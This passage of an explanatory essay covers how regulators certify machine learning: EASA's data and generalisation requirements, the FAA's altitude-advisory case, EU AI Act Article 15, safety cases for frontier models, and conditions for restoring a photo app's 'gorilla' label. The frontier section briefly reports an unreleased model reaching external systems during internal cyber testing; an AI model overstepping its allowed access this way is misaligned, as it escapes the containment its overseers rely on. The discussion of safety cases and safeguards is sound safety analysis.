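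The applicant also has to keep separate data for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. If the team retrains the network to fix a weakness found in the final test, it may need a new test set. EASA wants an analysis of how random starting weights affect the result, which would reveal the hidden differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of one network. It also wants developers to watch for changes in operating conditions that make the training data out of date. It doesn't currently accept systems that continue to learn in service.

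### Bounds and proofs as evidence

EASA requires applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and its guidance gives a classic example. Let n be the number of training examples, and let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of the chosen kind can label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the error in training and the error in use is then less than

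√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked have about 13,000 weights each. If d is also 13,000, which is probably too low, reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.6 billion training examples. A held-out test gives the same margin, at 95% confidence, with about 15,000 examples.

EASA recognises that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it allows bounds that come from the testing phase and don't depend on the size of the model, though these require a large test set. The generalisation bound that applicants can use in practice is therefore a careful test with a margin of error. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways to meet such objectives. EASA managed the project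 and has published its final report.

Formal proofs have a smaller role. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions, but notes that they seem limited to evaluating small regions around particular inputs. It expects them to be more necessary for checking that a network still behaves the same after engineers convert it to run on aircraft hardware. This property is easier to specify because the converted network can be compared with the original.

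*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a very large range of inputs. That is true if the objective is correctness on every input. For a system with five numerical inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, a proof over the whole range may be feasible, and it would be odd for a certifier to accept less. For a system that takes camera images, the applicant would first need a mathematical description of the possible inputs, which nobody has.

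EASA is cautious about all this evidence and limits the machine learning it will accept. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components graded C, D or E, and only if developers train the network on labelled examples before it enters service. EASA also doesn't relax its requirements when a network is a small part of a larger system.

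The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun with a real application, a small neural network proposed by Collins Aerospace that suggests fuel-saving or otherwise optimal cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower calculation. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, in which the pilot makes the decision, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show that the network complied with existing rules. Both regulators have therefore responded to the lack of theory in much the same way, by limiting the harm a network can do if it is wrong.

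### The EU AI Act

According to the page for its proposal, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. These requirements include Article 15, under which such systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

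The article requires providers to state a system's level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. The article also requires suitable measures against attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

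Article 15 sets no error rate and doesn't require a proof or a generalisation bound. What counts as "appropriate" will depend heavily on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and later aimed to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

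The companies also have more time, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

A consumer photo labeller would almost certainly fall outside these duties, because it isn't a safety component and sorting one's own pictures isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The list does include systems intended to infer sensitive characteristics such as race from people's faces or bodies, so a labeller designed to sort people by race could be covered, unless the Act banned it outright. But the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, and the gorilla label was a harmful mistake in a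 product with a harmless purpose.

Even if the duties did apply, a single accuracy figure could hide the error. Article 13 of the Act partly prevents this by requiring instructions to give performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. But a provider could still report equal accuracy for every group without saying which mistakes affect each one. In OpenAI's test of CLIP, for example, good accuracy on gender did not reveal the animal labels.

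### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models don't yet have an agreed set of tests to pass. In a safety case, like the one Waymo uses to approve its releases, the developer must explain why its evidence is enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Britain, for example, made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

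A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a safety case template for AI models in 2024. Its main claim is that a model lacks the abilities that would create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The argument divides this into claims about particular ways harm could occur, such as a model helping a novice break into a network. For each one, the developer designs test tasks that stand in for the real attack and reports how the model did.

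To prove the main claim, the argument needs a low score and evidence that the list of possible harms is complete, that the tasks are no harder than real attacks, and that the testers gave the model good tools and tried hard to get its best performance. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weak step. If the tasks were harder than a real attack, for instance, the model's failure would prove little.

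This argument works only for models that fail the tests. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The developer of such a model would have to argue that its safeguards can contain the model's abilities, which is usually harder to show than a lack of ability. Because the incident happened before release, a case written only for release would have come too late. In September 2026, OpenAI said such cases should be required before frontier training runs continue.

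The main objection to safety cases is that they can make weak evidence look convincing. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the document missed serious dangers and left many others unresolved. He concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the format encourages this kind of mistake, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

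Supporters of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people prepare and review them, and that the same weak reasoning would be harder to find without a written case. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to shorten them and rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would concentrate on what could go wrong. Reviewers can also record each reason for doubt and require the developer to answer it. This reply is persuasive where an independent regulator can refuse approval, but much weaker where a developer writes its own case, chooses its own reviewers and wants to release its model before its competitors release theirs.

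The chance that an argument is wrong also limits how low a risk it can establish. Suppose a developer's case puts the chance of a harmful error at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and the true rate is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about estimates of very small risks. More detailed calculations inside the argument won't help much, so the developer has to reduce the chance that the argument is wrong, or the harm that would follow if it were.

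### Conditions for restoring the "gorilla" label

No certifier currently has to approve the "gorilla" label, but a company could let an outside body set conditions for its return. The numbers below are examples, and the certifier would need five things:

1. A defined harm. The app files a photograph under "gorilla", or under any other word for an ape or monkey in any language it supports, when the photograph shows a person and contains no ape or monkey, real or pictured. This definition leaves out correct labels on pictures of visitors beside the gorilla enclosure.

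2. A tolerated rate. The limit might be one user in 200,000 with such an error anywhere in their library. Among 1.5 billion users, that would still allow 7,500 affected libraries. But if the app uses the label only to answer searches, and one user in 1,000 searches for it in a year, fewer than eight of those users would see an error, provided that the people who search are no more likely than others to have one. Somebody has to decide publicly whether that is acceptable.

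3. A test population. By the rule of three, the limit requires 600,000 users without a single error. They should be people whose photographs mainly show dark-skinned friends and family, taken on old phones as well as new ones, because a sample of all users could pass while this group did much worse. With their permission, the company would run the labeller over their libraries and keep the label hidden. At 5,000 photographs each, that is 3 billion photographs, but nobody has to check them all. Every harmful error is among the pictures that the labeller would call apes or monkeys. If these are one in 100,000, people have to check only 30,000.

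4. Monitoring. Every new version of the model would have to pass the same hidden test before replacing the old one. After release, the company would keep checking labelled photographs from users who agree to it, publish the number of errors, and let anyone report a wrong result, which William Damien couldn't do when his grandmother's portrait came up under "dog".

5. A fallback. The blocklist would stay ready, and the company would switch it back on for everyone if confirmed errors exceeded a number fixed in advance. A separate detector could also hide the label whenever it found a person in the picture. The certifier should give the company credit for this detector only as far as tests of the two models together support it, because both may fail on the same badly lit face.
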